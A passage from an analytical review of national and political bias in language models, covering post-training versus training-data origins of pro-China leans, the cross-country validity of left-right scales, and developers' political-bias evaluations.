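| Yi 1.5 | −0.47 | −0.72 | +0.22 | +0.88 |
| Mistral 7B | −0.73 | −2.77 | +0.60 | +2.64 |
| Llama 3 | about −0.2 | −0.96 | +0.06 | +0.69 |
| Gemma 4 | about −0.3 | −1.01 | +0.13 | +0.61 |

Qwen is the clearest case of a national lean that appears after post-training. Its base model had no detectable preference, although Bladon and Bent describe its pretraining text as mainly Chinese, and its post-trained version strongly favours China. They call this an 18-fold shift in the odds, but 18 to 1 (e^2.91) is the post-trained model's odds. The log-odds rose from −0.15 to +2.91, which multiplies the odds by about 21 (e^3.06).

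Qwen's preference for China also persisted when the researchers told it to answer as neutrally as possible, though its score on the "more justifiably" question fell from +3.09 to +1.37. Qwen favoured an invented country with a Chinese-sounding name, Zhaodong, and disfavoured one with an English-sounding name, Bretherland, so its preference did not come only from recalling facts about China's conduct. It favoured China far more when the other country was Japan (+4.39) or the United States (+4.34) than when it was Venezuela (+1.11) or Indonesia (+0.78).

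### How far the post-training evidence goes

Bladon and Bent conclude that the bias originates in post-training. The evidence supports this well for Qwen but much less for the other six model families.

Calling six of the seven base models near neutral is somewhat generous, because all six lean slightly against China and Mistral's −0.73 means odds of about 2 to 1. The seventh, GLM, leans against China more strongly, and Zhipu may already have mixed instruction examples into its training.

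Post-training might also have made existing preferences visible instead of creating new ones. It tends to make models more confident, which pushes every score away from zero. The three Western models all ended roughly four times as far from zero as they began, on the same side. Llama's scores, for example, imply that its probability of choosing China fell from about 45% to 28%. Post-training that only sharpened existing preferences could produce these shifts, but not Qwen's change of side from −0.15 to +2.91. Baichuan also changed sides, but its final score is too close to zero to be strong evidence.

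Bladon and Bent also acknowledge that a base model may have preferences that a choice between two letters does not bring out. Mistral's base version, for example, gave the two letters a combined probability of only 0.04% in English, so its score describes a tiny fraction of what it might have written. Even after post-training, the figure was only 9%. The scoring also had to account for Yi opening its reply with a bracket. Without that correction, Yi would have appeared to move towards China instead of away from it.

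The link with the developer's country is weaker still. Six of the seven models moved in the expected direction, Chinese ones towards China and Western ones away from it. If each direction were equally likely, the probability of a result at least this lopsided would be 2 × (7 + 1)/2⁷ = 0.125. A second test, which also uses the size of the shifts, gives *p* = 0.032. But both tests include GLM, whose base model Bladon and Bent set aside elsewhere as unreliable. Without GLM, five of six models moved in the expected direction, and the probability from the first test rises to 0.22.

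The Western models don't seem to favour their own countries much either. Mistral counts as a match because it moved against China, but it favoured France only in French (+0.45) and disfavoured it in English (−1.46). The American models disfavoured China least when its opponent was the United States, the opposite of what a national lean would predict. Only one of the four Chinese models clearly favoured China, so "Chinese models favour China" would be a poor summary of these results.

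When the models could explain themselves in a sentence or two before choosing, six of the seven scores kept their direction, but Qwen's fell to +0.84. Its actual choices were split almost evenly, because it tended to pick option B whichever country that was. A user who read only the answers might not have noticed any preference for China. However, the stories leave out Taiwan, Tiananmen, Xinjiang and Hong Kong, where the Chinese rules have the most effect, so they could miss the strongest leans of the other Chinese models.

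### Whether models resemble their creators

*Large Language Models Reflect the Ideology of their Creators* examines the developer's influence more broadly, by comparing how favourably a varied set of popular models described a large number of politically prominent people in the six official languages of the United Nations. The first version appeared in October 2024, and Dolan (2026) reports in *AI models tend to reflect the political ideologies of their creators* that the paper was published in *npj Artificial Intelligence*.

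According to a summary of the paper *LLMs Reflect the Ideology of their Creators*, Western and non-Western models disagreed about prominent actors in geopolitical conflicts. American models also differed from each other in how they treated people associated with progressive values, in ways that fit common assumptions about the companies that made them. The Chinese models divided into an internationally focused group and a domestically focused one.

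Differences between models from the same country are more useful for separating the two sources than differences between countries. American companies draw on much of the same English web, so differences between their models are hard to attribute to national training data. These differences suggest that company decisions matter, but they don't show at which stage, because companies also decide before post-training which web pages to filter out, which books to buy and how much text in each language to include. The study tested only finished products, so "creator" in its title covers both training data and post-training. The same model also gave different assessments in different languages, which a uniform company ideology would not produce.

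### How both explanations can be right

Waight and colleagues compared languages within the same finished model, while Bladon and Bent's main comparison was between stages of training in the same language. A model's lean can vary with both language and training stage, so neither result refutes the other. They also measured different things. Waight and colleagues compared the tone in which a model describes a government, and Bladon and Bent had it choose between two states in a dispute. A model could call the National People's Congress a rubber stamp and still answer that China was right to shoot down the plane.

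Bladon and Bent's own results also partly support the training-text explanation. In the table above, all seven base models were more favourable to China in Chinese than in English. If the direction were random, there would be a 1 in 64 chance of all seven agreeing. Post-training cannot explain this pattern, except perhaps in GLM. The shifts are small, however, and the translation may have caused them. A language model translated the stories into Chinese in the style of Xinhua, the state news agency, so the wording itself may have suggested sympathy for China.

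After post-training, the effect of using Chinese became much less consistent. Five models moved towards China and two away from it, and the average shift was not significantly larger than in the base models (*p* = 0.66). The cause of Mistral's large shift is uncertain, because the model was far more likely to answer with one of the two letters in Chinese than in English.

Post-training can weaken the influence of the training text as well as add to it. In an additional test, Waight and colleagues translated the post-training examples for their Llama models into Chinese without changing their meaning, and the effect of the scripted articles became smaller. A commercial developer that does most of its post-training in English may therefore leave more of what the model learned from state media in place when it answers in Chinese. That would explain why American models lean towards the Chinese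 government in Chinese without anyone having intended it. This is still a hypothesis, because the companies do not say how much of their post-training is in each language.

Training data and post-training probably push Chinese models in the same direction. The gap in censorship between DeepSeek-R1 and DeepSeek-V3 suggests that post-training affects answers on sensitive subjects, and Qwen's change suggests that it also affects answers on disputes between states. But neither result shows what the developers intended. Alibaba may have trained Qwen to favour China, or it may have changed Qwen's preferences between countries as a side effect of training for some other purpose, such as avoiding certain answers.

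### An experiment that could separate them

Bladon and Bent suggest testing models such as OLMo, whose developers publish versions from successive stages of training. This would show when a preference appears, and whether it comes from training on example answers or from later training on ratings. It would not show whether the pretraining text had made the preference more likely to develop, because all the versions share the same pretraining text.

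To find out whether a national lean comes from training data or post-training, researchers would have to vary both. They could train two models on the same data, except that one model's data would leave out state-coordinated articles and pages that copy them. Each model would then go through several kinds of post-training, such as neutral post-training in English, the same post-training in Chinese, and post-training that follows the Chinese rules. Models with the same post-training would differ only in their training data, and versions of the same model would differ only in their post-training.

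If state media are the main source of the lean, removing them from the training data should shrink the gap between Chinese and English answers, whatever the post-training. If post-training is the main source, the two copies of the model, trained with and without state media, should answer nearly alike whenever they receive the same post-training. Removing state media might also shrink the gap after English post-training but not after Chinese, in which case the effect of the text depends on the post-training. Comparing finished products from different companies cannot distinguish these possibilities, because the products differ in both training data and post-training.

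The researchers would need to measure both tone and choices between countries in the same models, in both languages, with independent translations. They would also need questions that a base model can answer. Waight and colleagues addressed this by giving every version the same brief post-training before testing it, which makes the answers comparable but leaves the original base model untested. A supplementary test could compare the probabilities that the base model assigns to two matched sentences, one praising a government and one criticising it.

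Removing the right pages would be difficult, since most of the state's wording reaches the web through other sites and a filter would miss whatever those sites had paraphrased. Training from scratch is also expensive. Continuing the pretraining of an existing model costs far less, but it would again put the state articles last, where they have the most influence. Mixing them evenly into a large amount of other Chinese text, at about the 1.64% found in CulturaX, would be a cheaper test and closer to how they appear in a commercial model's training data.

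## Whether one left-right axis works across countries

Tests with German, Norwegian and Swiss material put most models nearest to parties that people in those countries call left-wing. Calling the models left-wing in general, or comparing their scores across countries, makes sense only if people who want more redistribution also tend to want liberal rules on matters such as abortion and immigration in every country compared. In a country where economic and cultural views are unrelated, a single score mixes two separate things. If supporters of redistribution in some countries tend to want stricter rules on those matters instead, the same answers can count as left in one country and right in another.

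### The same answers in two party systems

Suppose every party has an economic score *e* from −1 (left) to +1 (right) and a cultural score *c* from −1 (liberal) to +1 (traditional). A model is at (−0.5, −0.8), moderately left-wing on the economy and strongly liberal on culture. Countries A and B have three parties each, and in both countries the parties lie on a straight line. The model's left-right score is its projection, the point on that line closest to the model:

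| | Country A | Country B |
|---|---|---|
| Parties | (−1, −1), (0, 0), (1, 1) | (−1, 1), (0, 0), (1, −1) |
| Left-right score | (*e* + *c*)/√2 | (*e* − *c*)/√2 |
| Scores of the outer parties | −1.41 and +1.41 | −1.41 and +1.41 |
| Model's score | −0.92 | +0.21 |
| Model's distance from the line | 0.21 | 0.92 |

In country A the model is on the left, about two thirds of the way from the centre to the left-wing party. In country B the same answers put it slightly on the right. The label "right" in country B was chosen here to match the economic scores, and a researcher who used it for the traditional end would report the model's position as −0.21 instead.

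The score for country B also leaves out most of what is distinctive about the model's position. The model's squared distance from the centre is 0.5² + 0.8² = 0.89. Country A's line captures 0.845 of this (95%), and country B's captures 0.045 (5%). Someone with no strong views, at (0.15, −0.15), would get the same score in country B, +0.21.

In country B, the model is closest to the centre party, but only because no party there combines left-wing economics with liberal culture. A score near the middle can therefore be as misleading as the models' GAL-TAN scores in the Netherlands. Reporting the model's distance from the left-right line alongside its score would warn readers of this.

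### How the two kinds of views go together

Countries do not all fit neatly on one left-right axis. Malka, Lelkes and Soto (2017), in *Are Cultural and Economic Conservatism Positively Correlated?*, used World Values Survey data on about 326,000 people in 99 nations, collected between 1989 and 2014. Within each nation, they correlated each of three cultural measures (sexual morality, immigration and women's role in the workforce) with each of two economic measures (social welfare and private ownership of business).

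If one axis worked everywhere, culturally right-wing people would also tend to be economically right-wing, and the correlations would be positive. Depending on the pair of measures, they were significantly positive in 7% to 21% of nations and significantly negative in 34% to 58%. The negative pattern was much more common in post-communist nations:

| Cultural and economic measure | Post-communist: positive | Post-communist: negative | Other nations: positive | Other nations: negative |
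|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual morality, welfare | 4% | 78% | 20% | 23% |
| Sexual morality, ownership | 4% | 67% | 28% | 23% |
| Immigration, welfare | 0% | 80% | 16% | 32% |
| Immigration, ownership | 0% | 84% | 11% | 46% |
| Women's role, welfare | 7% | 52% | 14% | 31% |
| Women's role, ownership | 4% | 56% | 10% | 26% |

Malka and colleagues describe the negative pattern as a contrast between protection and freedom. People with less education and income, and people who value security and certainty, tend to want both traditional rules and economic support from the state. In post-communist nations, economic equality was the official ideology for decades, so people who prefer the familiar may favor it. The positive pattern appeared mainly among people in developed, culturally liberal nations who follow politics closely. Malka and colleagues attribute this to exposure to politicians and journalists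 who present the two kinds of views as belonging together.

The correlations are small, however. The average for immigration and ownership in post-communist nations is −0.12, so one view accounts for little more than 1% of the variation in the other. In most of these countries, a person's economic views are a very poor guide to their cultural views, so these publics don't mirror the American one in the way country B mirrors country A. Some of the weakness comes from the questions, since several measures consist of a single question and the two parts of the welfare measure barely correlate with each other (0.22). Such random error pulls correlations towards zero but would not make so many of them negative.

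In *Multidimensional Political Attitudes and Polarization Across 141 Countries*, Ibrahim, Omari and Kaufman (2026) report a similar result from a newer and larger dataset. It combines 1,299 questions from nine international survey programmes and 23 national election studies, and covers 1.14 million people. The median correlation between social and economic positions was −0.015. The correlation was above +0.1 in only 19 of the 83 countries they could test, and was highest in the United States, at +0.70.

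This American figure is far higher than any Malka and colleagues found, perhaps partly because American election studies include many more political questions, which reduces random error. By the usual formula, the overall reliabilities of the two scales (0.75 and 0.69) would shrink a true correlation of 0.5 to 0.5 × √(0.75 × 0.69) = 0.36. The correlation probably shrinks more in the many countries where economic position is measured by one question about redistribution. So the United States may be a less extreme case than it appears. Still, a single axis seems to fit best there, and most tests of language models are based on American politics.

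*How different are cultural and economic ideology?* (2020), a review of the research, describes cultural and economic ideology as often moderately and sometimes strongly correlated, but reports that both the size and direction of the correlation vary between countries.

The word "left" also means different things in different countries. Ibrahim and colleagues compared people's social views with where they placed themselves on a left-right scale. In the United States and France, people further to the right tended to be more socially conservative (correlations of +0.51 and +0.50). In Slovakia (−0.20) and Czechia (−0.18), the relationship was slightly reversed, which Ibrahim and colleagues attribute to people associating "left" with the former communist regime. A Slovak who reads that a chatbot is "left-wing" may therefore expect it to be less socially liberal, while an American would expect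 it to be more so.

Parties can combine economic and cultural positions differently than voters do. In Western Europe, as Malka and colleagues note, parties that favor redistribution are mostly culturally liberal and parties that favor free markets are mostly traditional, but many voters want both redistribution and tradition and have no party that offers both. Some large parties in post-communist Europe do offer both. Poland's Law and Justice, for example, introduced generous child benefits and supports a near-total ban on abortion.

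Comparing a model only with political parties can hide its distance from voters. In most of Western Europe, a model that gives left-wing economic and liberal cultural answers will have a party close to it, so its answers will look ordinary for the country's politics. But the model may still be far from a large group of voters whose combination of views no party represents, and only a comparison with voters would show this.

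### Countries with other main divisions

A left-right scale can also miss a country's main conflict. Ibrahim and colleagues measured two further dimensions: democratic commitment, and anti-elite sentiment, which combines distrust of institutions with a belief that they are corrupt. Of the 81 countries with data on all four dimensions, 39 were most divided on one of these two. Iraq is at about the 15th percentile for division on both social and economic questions, but at the 93rd for division on anti-elite sentiment. Testing a model on taxes and abortion would reveal little about where it stands in Iraqi politics.

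South Korea and Israel have almost the same average on social liberalism, but opinions vary much more in Israel (a standard deviation of 0.78, compared with 0.30 in South Korea). A model could therefore be the same distance from the average citizen in both countries, yet fall far outside Korean opinion and well within Israeli opinion. A standard economic and cultural questionnaire also leaves out policy towards North Korea, so a model could score as progressive on it while giving the same answers as South Korean conservatives about the North. Such a questionnaire also cannot show whether a model is closer to the Democratic Progressive Party or the Kuomintang in Taiwan, where the main dispute is over relations with China.

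China has no competing parties to use as reference points, so researchers have to start from public opinion. In *China's Ideological Spectrum* (2018), Jennifer Pan and Yiqing Xu used a large online survey and found that Chinese people's opinions formed several dimensions. These dimensions were strongly related, although individual opinions were only loosely consistent. People who preferred authoritarian rule also tended to favour nationalism, state intervention in the economy and traditional values, while those who preferred democratic institutions tended to favour markets and were less attached to tradition.

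In China, "leftist" usually refers to defenders of state socialism, and liberals who want markets and elections are on the "right". A typical American or European model, whose answers favour both redistribution and liberal social rules, would match half of each camp's programme. Calling the model left-wing in a Chinese newspaper would suggest to readers that its answers favour more state control.

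### Manifesto scores across countries

RILE has the same weakness because it counts the same 26 categories as left or right in every country. A party that gives equal space to a bigger welfare state (left) and traditional morality (right) scores zero on these subjects. An opponent that gives equal space to free markets (right) and democracy (left) gets the same score.

Political scientists have criticised the fixed list for this reason. In 2006 Simon Franzmann and André Kaiser proposed working out separately for each country which categories distinguish left from right. This gives more sensible positions within a country, but scores of +10 in Poland and Spain then come from different sets of categories. Anyone building a political test for language models faces the same choice between fitting each country well and keeping countries comparable.

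### How to test whether a scale transfers

One check is the share of variance that the first dimension explains, or how much of the variation between people or parties a single line can capture. For two equally spread scores with correlation *r*, this share is (1 + |*r*|)/2. One line therefore captures 85% of the variation at the American correlation of +0.70, but only 51% at the median country's −0.015, which is hardly more than either score would capture alone.

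A high share shows that one axis is adequate within a country, but not that it is the same axis as in other countries. In both country A and country B, one line captures 100% of the differences between the parties, but the two lines are at right angles to each other.

Measurement invariance means that each question relates to the axis in the same way in every country. In the simplest version, a person's expected answer to a question is

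answer = *τ* + *λθ*

where *θ* is the person's position on the axis, *λ* is how strongly the question depends on that position, and *τ* is the answer of someone at zero. If *λ* is the same in two countries, researchers can compare differences between people within each country. To compare the countries' averages, they also need *τ* to be the same.

A left-right scale fitted to one country can misplace people from another. Suppose that support for tax-funded health care for everyone, from 0 to 1, is 0.5 − 0.4*θ* in the United States and 0.9 − 0.1*θ* in Denmark, where *θ* runs from −1 (left) to +1 (right). A Dane in the exact centre of Danish politics (*θ* = 0) has a support of 0.9. The American formula gives 0.9 only when *θ* = −1, so it would place this Dane, and any model that answered the same way, at the far left end of the scale.

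Ibrahim and colleagues partly checked invariance for their human respondents. They fitted each dimension separately in five regions of the world, then correlated the questions' discriminations, which correspond to *λ*, between regions. A correlation of 1 would mean that the same questions separate people best in both regions. The median was 0.91 for anti-elite sentiment, 0.57 for economic left-right and 0.28 for social liberalism. Democratic commitment had too few shared questions to test.

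The cultural scale therefore transfers worst across countries, and Ibrahim and colleagues treat their country results on it as a rough ranking, not as exact distances. The check also leaves out *τ*, so even the 0.91 does not establish that averages are comparable. Reports that a model is "socially liberal" in twenty countries rely on the kind of scale with the weakest support for such comparisons.

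The strictest practical check is to fit a scale in one country and see whether it puts another country's parties in the right order. The formula from country A gives all three parties in country B a score of zero, because their economic and cultural positions cancel out. The model still scores −0.92, so it appears to be left of every party in country B. A researcher who applies an American scale abroad may mistake this kind of result for an extreme lean. The economic scores alone work better, because they place the parties at −1, 0 and 1 in both countries and the model at −0.5 in each. Reporting economic and cultural scores separately loses less information than combining them, as long as the economic questions mean the same thing in both countries.

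### What studies of models have tested

Researchers have hardly applied these checks to language models. Chen and colleagues came close by predicting each party's position from the votes of the others, but they did this separately within the Netherlands, Norway and Spain. Their Dutch regression cannot order Norwegian parties because it needs votes on Dutch motions.

Levy Yeyati and colleagues, who compared models in English, Spanish and French, say they did not run a full test of measurement invariance. Five models would be too few to estimate *τ* and *λ* for 62 statements anyway, and asking the same model again does not add an independent respondent.

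Debevc and colleagues told models to answer the Political Compass Test in 14 languages as various kinds of political supporters. Changing the language often moved the scores by about 0.5 to 0.8 points, but usually kept the personas in the same arrangement, with the libertarian left far from the authoritarian right. Debevc and colleagues conclude that the models apply one broadly shared political map in every language. This does not show that the map fits each country's politics, because a model that played a Slovak left-winger by translating an American one's answers would produce the same arrangement while misrepresenting the Slovak left.

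A more promising approach is to place models on a scale that researchers have fitted to people. Ibrahim and colleagues report that Kaufman and others have done this with 65 language models in a separate paper, using the same questions and the parameters from the human survey data. Researchers could then say, for example, what share of Brazilians is more socially liberal than a given model, which is much easier to interpret than a point on a political compass. The placement would still be limited by how weakly the social scale transfers between countries. It also assumes that a model's answers are consistent with each other in the way a person's are, which is doubtful for models that agree with both a statement and its negation.

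### Whether "left" is the right word

Some researchers think models have much the same progressive profile everywhere. *Analyzing Political Bias in LLMs via Target-Oriented Sentiment Classification* (2025) tested how models judge the sentiment of texts towards politicians. In all the languages tested, the models were more positive about left-wing, centre-left and centrist politicians and more negative about those on the right and far right. Larger models had stronger and more consistent preferences. In Arabic, Llama 3 70B showed the negative result for the far right, but the smaller Llama 3 8B did not.

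The larger models were also more positive about the centre-right than the smaller ones were. This resembles the German questionnaires, in which GPT-4o agreed with the Christian Democrats about as often as it would by chance and with the AfD far less often. An aversion to the radical right would explain both results at least as well as a general preference for the left. The sentiment study also starts by placing politicians on a left-right scale and a political compass, so it cannot show whether those scales suit the politicians' countries.

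*Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* cites a finding that 96.3% of models are in the left-libertarian quadrant of the Political Compass Test. This is good evidence that models resemble each other, but it comes from one questionnaire. Giving the same questionnaire to more models cannot show that "left-libertarian" describes them equally well in Spain and in Taiwan.

Scores in different languages also do not show whether one left-right axis works across countries. *Multilingual Political Views of Large Language Models* found the strongest left-libertarian lean in English, and more centrist or right-leaning answers in Turkish, Slovenian and Romanian, depending on the model. This general drift towards the centre does not clearly match local opinion in Slovenia and Romania, post-communist countries where left-wing economic views go with traditional cultural ones. It could equally come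 from the models' weaker skills in these languages.

Nadeem and colleagues give 95% confidence intervals for their scores, from −2.1 to 0.0 in English, −1.6 to +0.2 in German and −1.0 to +0.9 in Spanish. These intervals overlap so much that they are consistent with both a common profile across the three languages and sizeable differences between them. With only 62 statements per language, failing to find a difference is weak evidence that there is none.

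A more cautious view is that the profile is real but that "left" describes it badly outside some party systems. Researchers can instead report that a model favours redistribution, environmental protection and liberal social rules, then check which parties in each country, if any, share that combination. The surveys best support this view, because the models' answers are regular enough to describe, but the relationship between economic and cultural opinions varies too much for one word to summarise both.

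The most sceptical view is that reports of a model's political lean are meaningful only within a single country. Levy Yeyati and colleagues give this view some support, concluding that a result from one language and one questionnaire does not automatically carry over to others. If this view were fully right, nobody could say whether a model is more one-sided in Poland than in Spain, and developers would have no basis for choosing which country's lean to correct first.

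Some comparisons between countries need no left-right axis. A researcher can test whether a model supports a wealth tax in each country, how often it refuses to answer, or how often it misstates a party's position. If a survey has asked the public the same policy question, the researcher can also compare the model's answer with theirs. It is mainly the combined left-right score that can't be compared across countries. Even within one country, such a score has limits. In Switzerland, models that agreed most with the left on a questionnaire moved towards the centre when asked to vote on referendums.

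### What developers say about other countries

Two large developers have published their own tests of political bias. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (9 October 2025) describes about 500 prompts on 100 topics, with five questions per topic ranging from emotionally charged liberal to emotionally charged conservative. GPT-5 grades the replies on five "axes": dismissing the user's view, amplifying it with charged language, stating political opinions as the model's own, covering only one side, and refusing without good reason.

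OpenAI began its political bias evaluation with American English. It says early results show that "the primary axes of bias are consistent across regions", and takes this as a sign that the method works globally. Nobody outside the company can check the claim, because OpenAI does not name the regions or languages or give any sample sizes or scores. Windows Central's *OpenAI says GPT‑5 cuts political bias* notes that the whole evaluation was internal and had no independent review.

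The claim is also narrower than it may sound, because these axes describe types of fault in a reply, not whether it leans left or right. Chatbots plausibly state opinions as their own or leave out one side in every country. But suppose a model gives one-sided answers to 5% of American questions and 20% of Hungarian ones, and favours opposite sides in the two countries. One-sided coverage could be the most common fault in both, so the axes would be consistent even though the amount and direction of the bias differed.

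The prompts, unlike the axes, are based on an American left-right line. OpenAI took its topics from the platforms of the major US parties and from cultural issues such as gender roles. The views of a Polish voter who wants higher child benefits and stricter abortion laws match neither the liberal nor the conservative version of the questions. Checking whether a reply has left out a legitimate view also requires knowing which views count as legitimate in that country. Determining this is harder in the Netherlands, with 15 parties, than in the United States.

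OpenAI also estimates that fewer than 0.01% of all ChatGPT replies to real users show signs of political bias, but most replies have nothing to do with politics. If 1% of replies were political, the estimate would still allow bias in up to 1% of the political ones. OpenAI does not break the estimate down by country. A year later, OpenAI's *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026) presented the same test as part of the company's preparation for elections around the world. OpenAI announced live vote counts for Brazil but published no bias results for Brazilian politics.

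Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (November 2025) is more explicit about its limits, stating that the test focuses mainly on current American politics and did not assess other countries. The test consists of 1,350 pairs of requests on 150 topics. Each pair asks for help from opposing political perspectives, such as the Democratic and Republican views of health care, and a model scores well if it helps both sides equally. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97%, Grok 4 96%, Claude Opus 4.1 95%, GPT-5 89% and Llama 4 Maverick 66%.

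These scores are consistent with the left-leaning questionnaire results, because a model can write equally good essays for both sides and still pick the left-wing answer when forced to choose. They also do not show how Claude treats German or Korean parties. Anthropic still reports results from the same number of pairs, topics and task types in the 2026 system card for Claude Sonnet 5.

Anthropic's method would be easier to use in other countries than a left-right score because it needs only two opposing views, not a common axis. For Taiwan, testers could ask a model for the best case for closer ties with Beijing and the best case against them. For Poland, separate pairs of prompts could cover child benefits and abortion. The pairs would have to be based on issues, because pairing parties would be less practical when 15 Dutch parties form 105 pairs.

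Taiwanese readers from both camps would have to judge a sample of the replies to check the grading. When Anthropic compared Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 as graders, the two models agreed on 92% of the American pairs, while human raters agreed on 85% in a similar evaluation. That agreement does not show that either model can accurately judge whether an account of the Kuomintang's position is fair.
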